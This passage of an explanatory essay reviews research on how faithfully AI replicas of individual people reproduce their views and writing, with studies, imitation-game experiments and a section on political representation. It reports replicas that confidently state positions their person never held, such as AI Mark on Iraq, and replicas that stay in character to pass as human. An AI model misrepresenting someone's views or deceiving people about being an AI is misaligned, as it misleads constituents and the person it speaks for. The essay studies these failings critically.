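The last column measures correlation instead. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues correlated all the participants' answers with their replicas' answers. A high value means that people who scored higher than others tended to have replicas that also scored higher. Full personal data did improve this correlation, but the average of 0.197 is still low. They compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

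Accuracy and correlation can change independently, as an example in the paper shows. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic replicas answer 3 for both, one point off each time. Full replicas might answer 3 and 5, also one point off each time, but the replica of the person who feels less in control now gives the higher rating. Peng and colleagues conclude that replicas are slightly better at ranking people than at predicting any one person's answer.

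### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. Park and colleagues later checked their own replicas for the same five and got more encouraging results on most of them.

A replica can have too little individuation, meaning that it captures too little of what sets its person apart from other people. In the mega-study, the full replicas' answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the people (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the people's own answers (0.252). The replicas' answers also varied less than the real ones on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Park and colleagues' demographic replicas had the same fault, matching an uninformed model 75% of the time and their own person 61% of the time. Replicas given interviews and survey answers matched the uninformed model 64% of the time and their own person 73% of the time.

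**Stereotyping.** Where the full replicas moved away from the uninformed model, they tended to move towards the person's demographic group. Their answers were only 0.132 away from those of the demographic replicas. In Park and colleagues' data, replicas with both sources agreed with the person slightly more often than with the demographic prediction (73% against 69%). Replicas with only the interview agreed slightly more often with the demographic prediction, so a two-hour interview about someone's life did not fully remove the model's assumptions about people like them.

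**Representation bias.** The mega-study's replicas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Some of this difference may come from how consistently people answer, because a replica will look less accurate for anyone whose answers change more, however well it represents their views. Park and colleagues found a gap of 2.7 points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups, but the groups also differed by 3.5 points in how consistently they repeated their own answers.

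**Ideological bias.** Replicas in the mega-study expressed more trust in people than their human counterparts did. Their answers were also more favourable to technology, showing more acceptance of algorithmic hiring and less concern about targeted advertising. Park and colleagues found almost no shift towards liberal or conservative answers in the replicas built from both sources, though these replicas also expressed more trust in other people than the participants did.

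**Hyper-rationality.** Models have more knowledge than most people and make fewer mistakes, so their replicas do too. On questions with correct answers, such as ones about fees and surcharges, the mega-study's replicas tended to answer perfectly. Richer material didn't fix this in Park and colleagues' economic games. In one game, players earned most by contributing nothing to a shared pot. Participants contributed 74% of their money on average, compared with 56% for the replicas given both sources. This is a serious fault in a replica of one person, because what somebody doesn't know helps determine what they think.

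### Why the studies seem to disagree

The early versions of the two studies gave very different impressions, partly because they calculated correlations differently. Park and colleagues took one person at a time and measured whether the replica's answers rose and fell with that person's from question to question. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and measured whether the replicas' answers rose and fell with people's from person to person. In this made-up example, three people rate their support for three policies from 0 to 10, with the replica's answer in brackets:

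| | More money for hospitals | Compulsory voting | Dearer parking | Correlation within the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 8 (9) | 6 (5) | 1 (2) | 0.95 |
| **Ben** | 9 (8) | 4 (5) | 2 (1) | 0.95 |
| **Cal** | 10 (9) | 5 (4) | 0 (1) | 0.99 |
| **Correlation across people** | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

Each replica has a correlation of at least 0.95 with its person, simply because everyone likes hospitals and hates paying for parking. But the replicas can't be used to tell who supports any one policy most. Cal likes hospitals the most and Ann the least, yet both their replicas answer 9. Every replica's answer is one point off, which gives an accuracy of 0.90 on the mega-study's measure. A system that gave the same answers of 9, 5 and 1 for all three people would score 0.93.

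Park and colleagues now publish both kinds of correlation, and the replicas look far better when judged only by the correlation within people. For replicas built from interviews, the correlation on personality scores is 0.83 within people and 0.56 across them. On the economic games, it is 0.48 within people and 0.11 across them.

But the method of calculation can't account for the whole disagreement. On survey questions, Park and colleagues' correlations across people range from 0.57 to 0.76, depending on the type of question and the material, far above 0.197. These are latent correlations, which estimate how strongly the attitudes behind the answers are related. They are usually higher than correlations between the answers themselves, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

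A more likely explanation is that the mega-study's test questions had less in common with the data used to build its replicas. More than half of the questions used to build them came from personality tests, but the replicas then had to predict reactions to particular articles, adverts and job offers. Park and colleagues' survey replicas were tested on topics closer to their source material. To predict whether somebody thought sex before marriage was wrong, the model could look up what they had said about sex between teenagers. When the same replicas were tested on economic games, for which the interviews contained almost no relevant information, their correlations dropped below the mega-study's average. The same set of replicas can therefore score very well or very badly depending on the questions, so a fidelity score is of little use without a description of what the tester asked.

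Peng and colleagues also suspected that the interviews had covered the test questions directly, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't judge the overlap without the transcripts. The worry was reasonable, since both the interviewer and the survey had asked people whether their mother worked while they were growing up. In the latest version of their paper, Park and colleagues report that they checked all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions, using a model and then human reviewers, and dropped 27 survey questions that nearly duplicated something in the interview. Keeping those questions would have raised the interview replicas' accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%.

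The researchers also ran the comparison on only the questions whose answers the transcript neither contained nor clearly implied. On these, the interview replicas still beat the demographic ones by five points. This shows that the replicas weren't merely looking up answers in the transcripts, but it also confirms that their advantage shrinks as questions get further from the interview material. Outsiders can't rerun the interview analysis because the transcripts are private. Three of the paper's authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people.

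A model's training data may also include the test itself. Peng and colleagues tried two versions of an experiment on defaults, in which people tend to keep the option they already have. The replicas showed a strong default effect in a famous published version and none in a new one. They had probably learned the published finding in training, and a tester who used only well-known questionnaires would have mistaken this for evidence that the replicas represented the participants.

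### Matching the average without matching the person

Companies and researchers often defend replicas by showing that a thousand of them reproduce the average result of a survey or an experiment. Wang and colleagues (September 2026) explain that this is poor evidence about individuals, because randomly shuffling the replicas' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged while breaking any link between each replica's answers and its person.

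A stricter proposed standard, statistical substitutability, is the extent to which replicas' answers can reduce the number of real people a study needs while keeping its conclusions valid. Under the proposed method, researchers question a limited number of real participants, compare their answers with their replicas' answers, and use the errors to correct the average of a much larger group of replicas. The correction removes any overall bias, but it makes the estimate more precise only if the replicas track individual differences well enough.

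In an experiment, the researchers first have to remove the effect of the experimental condition, since it can push people and replicas in the same direction and create a correlation that has nothing to do with individuals. They subtract from each person's answer the average for that person's condition, do the same with the replicas, and correlate what is left:

ρ = correlation between (person's answer − average of people in that condition) and (replica's answer − average of replicas in that condition)

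An unlimited supply of replicas can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most about ρ². A correlation of ρ = 0.1 therefore reduces the number of human participants needed by at most 1%.

Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 classic experiments on judgement in Twin-2K-500, using replicas that ran on GPT-4.1-mini. The median ρ across the experiments was 0.028. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcome is presented as a gain or as a loss. The replicas showed this effect too, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 in people, but ρ was only 0.003, so their answers contained practically no information about who would answer above or below the average. The highest ρ, 0.26, came from an experiment in which the replicas' average effect was in the wrong direction.

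Even the best of these correlations, 0.26, would let a study recruit at most about 6.7% fewer human participants, since 0.26² is about 0.067. Wang and colleagues simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of their planned participants and tried to make up the shortfall with replicas, which requires a correlation of about 0.32. At the original sample sizes, this approach failed in all 500 trials of every experiment.

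They then chose an easier case, a study in which American Democrats and Republicans guessed how the other party would rate them. Party affects such guesses, so telling a model the person's party should help it predict them. GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation of the six models, at 0.222. The older GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.190, and a newer version of Qwen did slightly worse than its predecessor.

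The replicas may be better than these low values suggest. A single answer in a one-off experiment depends a good deal on chance, which no replica can predict. If two answers by the same person correlate at 0.44, the average for Park and colleagues' economic games, even a perfect model of the person's underlying tendency would correlate with a single answer at only about √0.44 = 0.66. Wang and colleagues had no reason to adjust for this, because a researcher who wants to replace human answers has to predict them with the noise included, but someone judging fidelity should. However, when Park and colleagues corrected the games for inconsistency, the interview replicas' correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.19.

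### Raising the individual signal

Combining different kinds of material has the clearest record of improving individual prediction. In Park and colleagues' data, adding survey answers to interviews raised the correlation across people from 0.57 to 0.64 on questions with ranked options. On yes-or-no questions it rose from 0.65 to 0.76, though those two figures cover slightly different sets of questions. The two sources complemented each other because interviews were better for facts about people's lives and survey answers were better for their attitudes.

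Better models help in some settings. Moving from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of Park and colleagues' replicas built from both sources from 68.3% to 72.8%. Peng and colleagues gained less from changing models. They tried several, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely answer.

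They also tested whether another method could predict more from the 500 answers than the models did. For each outcome, they trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the answers of up to 650 other participants. Its average correlation never reached 0.29. The replicas did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people, without having seen anyone's answers to the new questions. This suggests that the 500 answers were the main limit in that study, and that a better model would not have predicted much more from them.

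Fine-tuning produced the highest survey accuracy. Park and colleagues trained the open-weights model Qwen3.5-27B on the interviews and answers of four-fifths of the participants and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had tested everyone. The model reached 75.2%, compared with 69.0% without fine-tuning. When they trained it on demographic details alone, it reached only 62.2%, so the gain depended on detailed material about each person. The drawback is that this training requires other people's answers to the test questions, which wouldn't exist for a question nobody has asked before.

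Training a replica for accuracy can almost erase the differences between people. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model had the lowest error of any replica, 0.24, because it gave nearly everybody the same answer. A builder who tracked only the error would have counted this as progress.

Park and colleagues suggest adding records of what people do, such as their everyday computer use, to what they say about themselves. That might help most with decisions, where self-description has failed so far. A more modest improvement might be to have the model state a probability for each answer option instead of picking one. When Park and colleagues tried this for 200 participants, the probabilities were well calibrated, neither too confident nor too cautious. A replica that worked this way could indicate uncertainty about its person's views on Iraq, where AI Mark produced a confident paragraph.

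### Testing a single replica

A tester with only one replica can't calculate a correlation across people, but can still measure individuation by comparing the replica with a generic one. For AI Mark, the generic version would be the same model instructed to answer as a typical Labour MP. The questions should be ones on which Labour MPs disagree, since both versions will get the party line right.

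Suppose Sewards answers 100 such questions and repeats 85 of his answers a few weeks later. His replica matches 70 of the original answers and the generic Labour MP matches 60. The replica's normalised accuracy is 70 / 85 = 0.82, but the generic MP already scores 0.71. Sewards's second attempt matches 25 more answers than the generic MP does, and the replica matches 10 more, or 40% of that gap.

Even that could be luck. If only the replica was right on 20 questions and only the generic MP was right on 10, two equally good replicas would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Park and colleagues could average across a thousand people, so chance errors on individual questions largely cancelled out. A tester with only one person needs more questions, probably several hundred, and Sewards would have to answer all of them twice.

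## Judging a replica by whether people who know the person recognise it

Testing AI Mark on several hundred questions would take hours of Sewards's time. His friends and staff already know how he writes and what he tends to think, so they could talk to the chatbot for a few minutes and judge whether it seemed like him. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Asking Sewards's friends and staff is a stricter version of this test, because the judge has to recognise one particular person.

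The main argument for using judges who know the person is that they notice whether the replica's words fit both the person and the situation. In an experiment by Wellyanto and colleagues, a friend of the man being imitated grew suspicious because the replica wrote "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation, when the real man often saves it for the end. Neither Burrows's Delta nor LambdaG would detect this mistake, because the phrase and its spelling were right, and no questionnaire would cover it. Whether a joke sounds like somebody also depends on context, including what they know, who they are talking to and what they would consider going too far.

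Wellyanto and colleagues argue that people recognise identity in conversation instead of grading it, and that those closest to a person are the most discerning judges. Guo and colleagues offer some support for this, as friends in their study picked out the volunteer's real replies and strangers could not. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, describes a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different measuring instruments. On this view, a replica's fidelity is defined only for a given judge and procedure.

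### From expert readers to friends

An early study of this kind, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023), used experts on Daniel Dennett's work to test a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on his writing. The researchers asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions, and collected four of the model's answers to each without choosing the best ones. Participants then tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five.

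The 25 experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance. The experts' result is better than it may look, because their wrong choices were spread over four machine answers, which each drew only about 12% of the choices on average.

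Schwitzgebel and colleagues did not consider this a Turing test. The experts read finished answers and couldn't ask follow-up questions. Their expertise was also in Dennett's published work, which the model had learned from. Some of the model's answers were in Dennett's style but took positions he would not have endorsed, so an expert could pick an answer that Dennett would have disagreed with.

Shi and colleagues moved the test to live chat between people who knew each other. Their 114 participants held three-minute conversations, each with either someone they knew or a replica of that person, and there were 12 such people in all. Some conversations started from a general topic, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and others from a personal one, such as a favourite holiday. The software delayed the replicas' messages to match each person's typing speed. Afterwards the judge rated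 the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). The pass rate is the share of conversations in which the judge decided that the partner was human:

| Chat partner | Conversations | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, prompted, with memory** | 93 | 5.41% |
| **o1, prompted, with memory** | 90 | 12.50% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory** | 96 | 25.00% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory** | 94 | 25.43% |
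| **Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, no memory** | 93 | 42.11% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history, with memory** | 108 | 44.44% |
| **The real person** | 285 | 70.53% |

Judges mistook the real person for a machine in nearly three conversations out of ten, so a replica shouldn't be expected to score 100%. They accepted the real person as real in 70.53% of conversations and the best replica in 44.44%, which gives the replica a relative score of 44.44 / 70.53 = 0.63, by the same reasoning as normalised accuracy. Fine-tuning made the biggest difference, and a small model trained on somebody's messages did much better than larger models that only had a sample in the prompt. The prompted models sounded too polished and enthusiastic, even when they used the person's abbreviations and emojis. Memory added only 2.3 percentage points, well within sampling error, and the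 models sometimes brought up remembered details where they didn't belong.

These pass rates have a weakness as a measure of fidelity, because every human partner in the study was the right person and judges only had to decide whether the partner was a machine. A replica of somebody else with a casual texting style might have passed nearly as often. Testing whether judges recognise the person requires impostors who are convincingly human.

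### Choosing between the person and an impersonator

Wellyanto and colleagues introduced the Personal Imitation Game, which restores the three players of Turing's original game. An interrogator shares a text chat with two people, called X and Y. One is the target, a friend of the interrogator, who writes naturally. The other is an impersonator, who also knows the target and tries to pass as them. After at most ten minutes, the interrogator decides which is the target and says how confident they are.

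The interrogator, the target and the impersonator discuss a set problem, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The rules forbid unrelated personal questions, such as what somebody gave you for your last birthday, because the answer would immediately expose the impersonator. If the interrogator chooses correctly, the interrogator and the target win $5 each. Otherwise the impersonator wins $10.

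The first games used only human players. Ten groups of three friends played three rounds each, swapping roles every round. The interrogators identified the target in 17 of the 30 rounds (57%), but their average confidence was 80%.

A second study used the replica of the lead author, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Twenty friends who had known him for two to thirteen years took part in pairs, without knowing that an AI was playing. In the first round, the replica took the author's place as the target, one friend tried to impersonate him, and the other friend judged. The second round was an ordinary human game to keep up the deception. In the third, each friend chose between the author and the replica, believing that the impersonator was the other friend. This belief helps in measuring fidelity because it gave the judges no particular reason to look for a machine.

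| Whom the interrogator chose | Rounds | 95% confidence interval | Chance of a split at least this uneven from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The real person over a friend imitating them** | 17 of 30 | 39% to 73% | 0.58 |
| **The replica over a friend imitating the author** | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | 0.34 |
| **The author over the replica** | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% | 0.26 |

None of these results differs from chance at the usual 5% level, which would have taken 21 correct choices out of 30, 9 out of 10, or 15 out of 20. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that the replica imitates the author better than his friends do, but is not quite as convincing as the author himself. The results also don't show that the replica was indistinguishable from the author, because the third interval includes rates as high as 82%. If friends can really pick out the author 65% of the time, a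 study would need roughly 90 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The third round also complicates the comparison because the author was answering two chats at once, which may have made him less like himself. His friends had already read the replica's messages in the first round, and half of them had practised imitating him, which may have helped them. The replica was always the target in the first round and always the impersonator in the third, so its apparent fall from 70% to 35% could come from the change of topic or from the friends' experience. The study also imitated only one man, who had built the system and invited his own friends to judge it. Google has since deprecated Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers did no fine-tuning, so these rates are weak evidence of what a builder could achieve now.

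### What judges notice

After the all-human games, the researchers interviewed the players and sorted the clues they mentioned into twelve kinds. Most groups relied on four: word choice, spelling and other character-level habits (including typos and emojis), diligence, and sociability. They rarely mentioned values and preferences, response speed or demographic details. Friends in this game therefore judge mostly voice and surface personality.

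Part of the reason may be the topics, since one like saving an elephant gives writers little chance to reveal their views on matters such as taxes. A tester who cared about views could choose subjects on which the friends already know the person's opinions. The interviews also record only the clues people remembered using, and the researchers did not check which clues led to correct choices. Style certainly misled some judges, since five of the seven friends who chose the replica over the author said they had relied on it.

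Other friends spotted the replica because it overused the person's real habits. One complained about too many emojis, and another noticed "Yo bruh" three times in identical formatting. This is good evidence that friends can detect the kind of caricature that raw LambdaG might score highly.

The replica also reacted wrongly to what people told it. One interrogator called it incompetent and got no response, though the author would have pushed back. Another recognised the real author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The replica saw the same exchange but didn't pick up on the reference. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told the model to stay on topic, which would discourage arguments and reminiscing. The prompt also told the model not to repeat messages, but it evidently still did. When the researchers asked at the end whether any player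 might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 friends said they had suspected it.

In Shi and colleagues' study, the most reliable way to expose a replica was to ask about recent events or the chat partner's surroundings. One judge, chatting about a football party, asked about the latest Super Bowl halftime show. Asking directly whether the partner was an AI didn't work, because the models stayed in character. Questions about the news are a poor measure of fidelity, though, because a replica that could search the web would pass more often without representing its person any better.

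### How much a friend's verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how much evidence these verdicts provide. In the all-human games, interrogators chose the real target 17 times and the impostor 13 times, so a chosen player was only 17 / 13 = 1.3 times as likely to be the target as the impostor. In Shi and colleagues' data, a verdict of "human" was 70.53 / 44.44 = 1.6 times as probable for the real person as for the best fine-tuned replica, and 2.8 times as probable as for the best prompted one. One friend's approval therefore changes the odds only slightly. Human impostors won 43% of the time without having the target's memories or opinions, so a replica's passing is weak evidence that it has them.

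Brunet proposes a score for the replica itself. For a choice between two players it is

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

where accuracy is the share of rounds in which the judge identifies the real person. A judge who is right half the time gives a score of 1, and a judge who is always right gives 0. A judge who is always wrong also gives 0, because anyone who consistently picks the replica must be able to tell the two apart. The author was chosen over his replica in 65% of rounds, which makes the score 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. But small samples lower this score. Twenty rounds of pure guessing would produce 0.82 on average, because luck rarely splits them exactly ten to ten. Brunet suggests reporting the average over judges and also the score for the most discerning one, which is the more relevant figure if a single suspicious colleague could cause trouble.

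Close friends are not always good judges. Shi and colleagues found that judges who texted the person often, and those with more experience of AI, were better at spotting the replica. Siblings and close friends who seldom texted the person struggled. This makes sense, because someone can know a brother well without knowing how he types. In the Personal Imitation Game, the closest group of friends got all three rounds wrong, while two other close groups got every round right. Ten groups are too few to establish a pattern, but knowing the target well helps the impersonator as much as the interrogator.

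Different people also know different sides of the person. Wellyanto and colleagues built an early prototype from only the author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, and it was polite and reserved. One built from only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious. His mother might have accepted the first and rejected the second, although both reflected ways he really writes. A tester should therefore recruit judges from the relationships in which the replica will be used. For AI Mark, people who have exchanged letters with Sewards about their problems would be better judges than his old schoolfriends.

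Suitable judges are in short supply. A friend who has learned the replica's habits can no longer judge the next version afresh, and Wellyanto and colleagues note that a study comparing the parts of their system would need people who had never encountered it. Few people have 90 friends who text them regularly. A builder can run an authorship test after every change, but may find enough friends of the person for only one or two rounds of testing.

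Recognition tests can also make a replica easier to detect than it would be in ordinary use. People in these studies knew that someone might be deceiving them, whereas most people reading a message from a friend assume the friend wrote it. A replica that fails such a test could still fool the person's friends for weeks.

### The person as judge

There is good reason to doubt that people judge imitations of their own style better than a friend would, even though they know how they write to everyone. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people doing writing tasks in which they wanted to sound like themselves, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. Each participant wrote alone for two of the tasks. For four others, they listed some details, OpenAI's o4-mini turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and the participant edited it to match their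 own style.

The researchers compared the texts using the LUAR style embedding. Editing moved the drafts away from the model's writing and towards the participants' own unassisted writing, but the edited texts were still much closer to the model's. Each participant's edited texts were also closer to other people's edited texts than to that participant's unassisted writing, which suggests that everyone had left similar traces of the model in place. The participants didn't seem to notice, since they rated the edited drafts on a 1-to-5 scale as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone.

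Baumler and colleagues give two possible explanations. The participants may have missed the remaining traces, perhaps because they looked for well-known signs such as dashes and the word "delve". Or they may have seen the differences and not considered them part of their style. In the second case, their ratings wouldn't be mistaken, and LUAR would be measuring something they didn't care about. Their ratings and LUAR's measurements were only weakly correlated (0.244).

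The first explanation fits the forensic linguists' view of style, since writers who hardly notice their own habits will also be poor at noticing when those habits are missing. But LUAR had only two samples of each person's own writing, both from different tasks than the edited drafts. It may also respond to machine text in general, as Zeng and Nini suspected. The measurements could therefore understate how much the edited drafts sounded like their editors. The study didn't test whether the participants' friends would have noticed anything.

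### Fidelity or leniency

A person who approves of a replica's writing may recognise themselves in it or may just be easy to please. Baumler and colleagues' participants rated the unedited drafts clearly lower than the edited ones, so they did not approve of everything. They may still have been generous towards text they had just spent several minutes improving.

Other evidence suggests people can be stricter with their own replicas than with other people's. In *Knowing Ourselves Through Others* (2025), Matsuda, Takezawa and colleagues built replicas of 12 members of a research laboratory, each with a synthetic voice and a moving face. Each member debated a colleague, the colleague's replica and their own. Members rated the colleague's replica as reflecting that person's characteristics, but rated their own no better than neutral. Similarly, in *I don't like my avatar* (2025), participants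 were highly critical of their own virtual faces and more lenient about their partners'.

These results count against the idea that people always flatter their own replicas, but they don't show that people judge them accurately. The sample was only twelve colleagues, who may have been polite about one another. Many people also dislike seeing and hearing themselves, which wouldn't affect how they judge a replica that only writes.

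A person's idea of themselves can also change during the test. Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, had a model read 90 days of work chats and meeting transcripts from each of 20 employees and rate their communication style on a standard questionnaire. The employees rated themselves on the same questions, then compared the two sets of ratings and read the examples supporting the model's ratings. In 73 of 411 reviews, they moved their own rating towards the model's. One employee had said they seldom made people laugh, but changed their mind after seeing the examples.

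Some of these changes were probably corrections, since the examples came from real conversations. Others may have been compliments that people were happy to accept, because the model tended to overrate desirable traits such as being well organised. Shang and colleagues also found that people sometimes described an ideal self. When the employees compared unlabelled replies to imagined work situations, they ranked the reply based on the model's profile first 42.5% of the time, the generic reply 32.5%, and the reply based on their own self-ratings 25%. The profile replies also drew on examples of the person's behaviour, so comparing them with the self-rating replies isn't entirely fair, but the self-rating replies did no better than the generic ones, which used no information about the person.

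A blind test can separate fidelity from leniency. The tester mixes the person's old messages with messages from the replica and from a generic imitation, such as the same model with only a short description of the person. The person then marks the ones they think they wrote. Here are invented results for two people:

| | Own messages accepted | Replica's messages accepted | Generic messages accepted |
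|---|---|---|---|
| **First person** | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| **Second person** | 70% | 60% | 15% |

The first person accepts more of the replica's messages but also accepts nearly everything else, so their 90% approval rate mostly reflects leniency. The second person rejects many messages they really wrote but accepts the replica's four times as often as the generic ones, which is much better evidence of fidelity despite the lower approval rate. The old messages should be ones the person has forgotten, because otherwise they will recognise them from memory.

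Views need a different procedure because Sewards is a better authority on his own opinion about Iraq than any friend is. But reading a fluent answer under his own name could influence what he decides he thinks, so he should write down his answer before he sees the chatbot's.

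## The view that a representative needs authority, not resemblance

If Sewards had never agreed to AI Mark, nothing it told a constituent would count as his word, even if its prose passed an authorship test, its answers matched his as often as his own did when he was asked again, and his staff couldn't tell the two apart. Similarly, a client's identical twin can't settle the client's lawsuit without permission, however alike the two of them think. A solicitor who has permission can settle it, even if they disagree with the client about everything and write nothing like them.

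On this view, a fidelity score can't make a replica anyone's representative. The score measures how similar two sets of text are, but authority comes from something the person does, such as signing a form or appointing an agent, and the person can take it back. If Sewards withdrew his permission, the chatbot would no longer speak for him, even though it would be as accurate as before.

### Pitkin's account of representation

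The classic analysis of representation is the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). In her account, to represent something is to make it present in some sense although it is literally absent. People use the word in several ways, and four of them are relevant to replicas.

The first is authorisation, which Pitkin traces to Thomas Hobbes. A representative is someone whom others have given the right to act for them, and those who gave it bear the consequences. Pitkin objects that a representative, once authorised, could ignore everybody's wishes for years and still count as representing them. Other theorists define a representative as someone who must eventually answer to the people represented. Pitkin thinks accountability has the same gap, because it sets no standard for what the representative does in the meantime.

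The tests in the previous three sections measure resemblance. John Adams wanted a legislature to be a portrait of the people in miniature, and Pitkin calls this descriptive representation. She accepts that a good likeness provides information, as a map or a survey sample does. But we can hold representatives to account only for what they do, not for how closely they resemble the people they represent.

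Her own answer is that representing people means acting in their interest, in a way that responds to them. Representatives use judgement and may sometimes go against people's wishes, but they shouldn't do so persistently without a good explanation.

Pitkin therefore only partly supports the view that authority matters and resemblance doesn't. She agrees that resemblance can't create a representative, but she thinks permission alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't determine how the representative should behave. A replica that regularly misstated a person's views would fail her standard even if that person had consented to it.

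### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists disagree about how closely representatives should follow the wishes of the people they represent. Under the delegate model, they carry out instructions. Under the trustee model, they decide for themselves what would be best. Edmund Burke defended trusteeship in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that an MP who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. (In everyday use, a delegate is anyone sent to act for somebody else, with or without instructions.)

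A replica on the delegate model would repeat views its person has already stated. It needs a dated record of those views and a reliable way to detect when the record doesn't cover a subject. When asked about Iraq, AI Mark should have replied that Sewards hadn't spoken about it. A tester would count how often the replica reports a recorded position correctly, and how often it declines to answer when none is recorded.

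A replica on the trustee model would give the answer its person would reach after thinking the matter through. It has to reproduce Sewards's judgement rather than use GPT-4o mini's, because nobody in Leeds chose the model's judgement in the way that Burke's voters chose his. Ordinary survey questions don't test this well, because people answer them quickly and without preparation. The tester would have to give Sewards a briefing, the main arguments and a few days to think, then compare the replica's answer with his considered one.

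The delegate and trustee standards can conflict. Suppose someone answers 100 questions and changes 20 of the answers after reflection. A replica that reproduces all the original answers scores 100% as a delegate and 80% as a trustee, while one that predicts all the considered answers scores the reverse. No replica can score 100% on both, so the builder and the person have to decide which standard they want.

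The trustee standard is also easier to abuse. Peng and colleagues found that replicas tend to show more knowledge than the people they imitate, so a builder could excuse almost any disagreement by saying the replica gave the answer its person would reach with better information. Unless the person goes through the evidence and reaches that answer, nobody can tell whether it is their considered view or just the model's output.

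Pitkin thought each model captured part of the truth. Her position, applied to a replica, would probably let it go beyond the person's record, provided it told them when it did so and gave its reasons in time for them to overrule it.

### Why permission may require measurement

Authorising a replica can be risky, because other people may then hold the person to what it says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. That chatbot didn't imitate anyone, but a person who authorises an inaccurate replica may similarly have to answer for statements they would reject.

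Even if authority is what makes something a representative, the best argument for measuring fidelity is that informed consent depends on it. Nobody can read in advance everything a replica will say, so to give meaningful permission, a person needs to know roughly how often it will misstate their views, and on which subjects.

Defenders of the authority view can reply that people appoint human agents without testing them. Voters, for example, don't make candidates predict their constituents' answers to a questionnaire. But a human agent who is unsure can ask the person they represent, and one who does badly can lose the job. A replica can give the same wrong answer to hundreds of people before the person it represents hears about it.

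A better reply is that the person can limit what they permit the replica to do. A replica that can only read out twenty approved answers needs little testing of its views, because its person has already seen everything it can say. The more freedom a replica has to say or do something new, the more it needs testing, and the score it should reach depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Measurement still can't replace permission, because even an accurate replica is only an imitation if its person never approved it.

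### Who authorised the replicas already in use

The public cases differ in who gave permission and what the replica was allowed to do. None is known to have come with a published fidelity test.

| Replica | Who authorised it | What it could commit the person to |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Anno, Tokyo, 2024** | Takahiro Anno, as a candidate | Campaign promises |
| **Video of Christopher Pelkey, Arizona, 2025** | His sister, after his death | Forgiveness of his killer |
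| **AI Mark, England, 2025** | Mark Sewards | Political positions, but no votes in Parliament |
| **PMX AI, Malaysia, 2026** | The prime minister's party, with support from his office | Government policy and, under the plans, dealings with citizens |
| **AI Zuckerberg, Meta, in development in 2026** | Apparently Mark Zuckerberg, who helps test it | Whatever employees take as his decision |

Permission is clearest for AI Mark. The head of Neural Voice, a start-up in Sewards's constituency, suggested the idea, and Sewards writes that he said yes to something like a clever voicemail. Euronews (2025) reports that he told constituents it wouldn't replace his official duties. Before the launch, he and the company tested whether people could manipulate the chatbot into saying something horrific, which checked its safety but not its fidelity. After the launch, he read every transcript so that his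 office wouldn't miss a constituent's question. This gave him a chance to correct the chatbot, as Pitkin's standard would require, but it meant the project saved him no time.

Sewards could authorise a chatbot to speak for him, but it is less obvious that he could authorise one to speak as the constituency's MP. His chatbot greeted callers as "AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley". The Nightly recounts that when a Washington Post reporter asked which issues mattered most to his constituents, it replied that it didn't have that information. Pitkin would consider this a serious failing, since an MP's job is to respond to constituents. MPs' unelected staff also draft replies for them, but a caseworker who doesn't know what constituents care about can find out.

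Voters in Brighton Pavilion did get a say, and they did not elect Steve Endacott, Neural Voice's chairman. He stood for Parliament there in 2024 through an avatar called AI Steve, according to Lib Dem Voice's *AI Chatbots should not play a role in our parliamentary democracy*.

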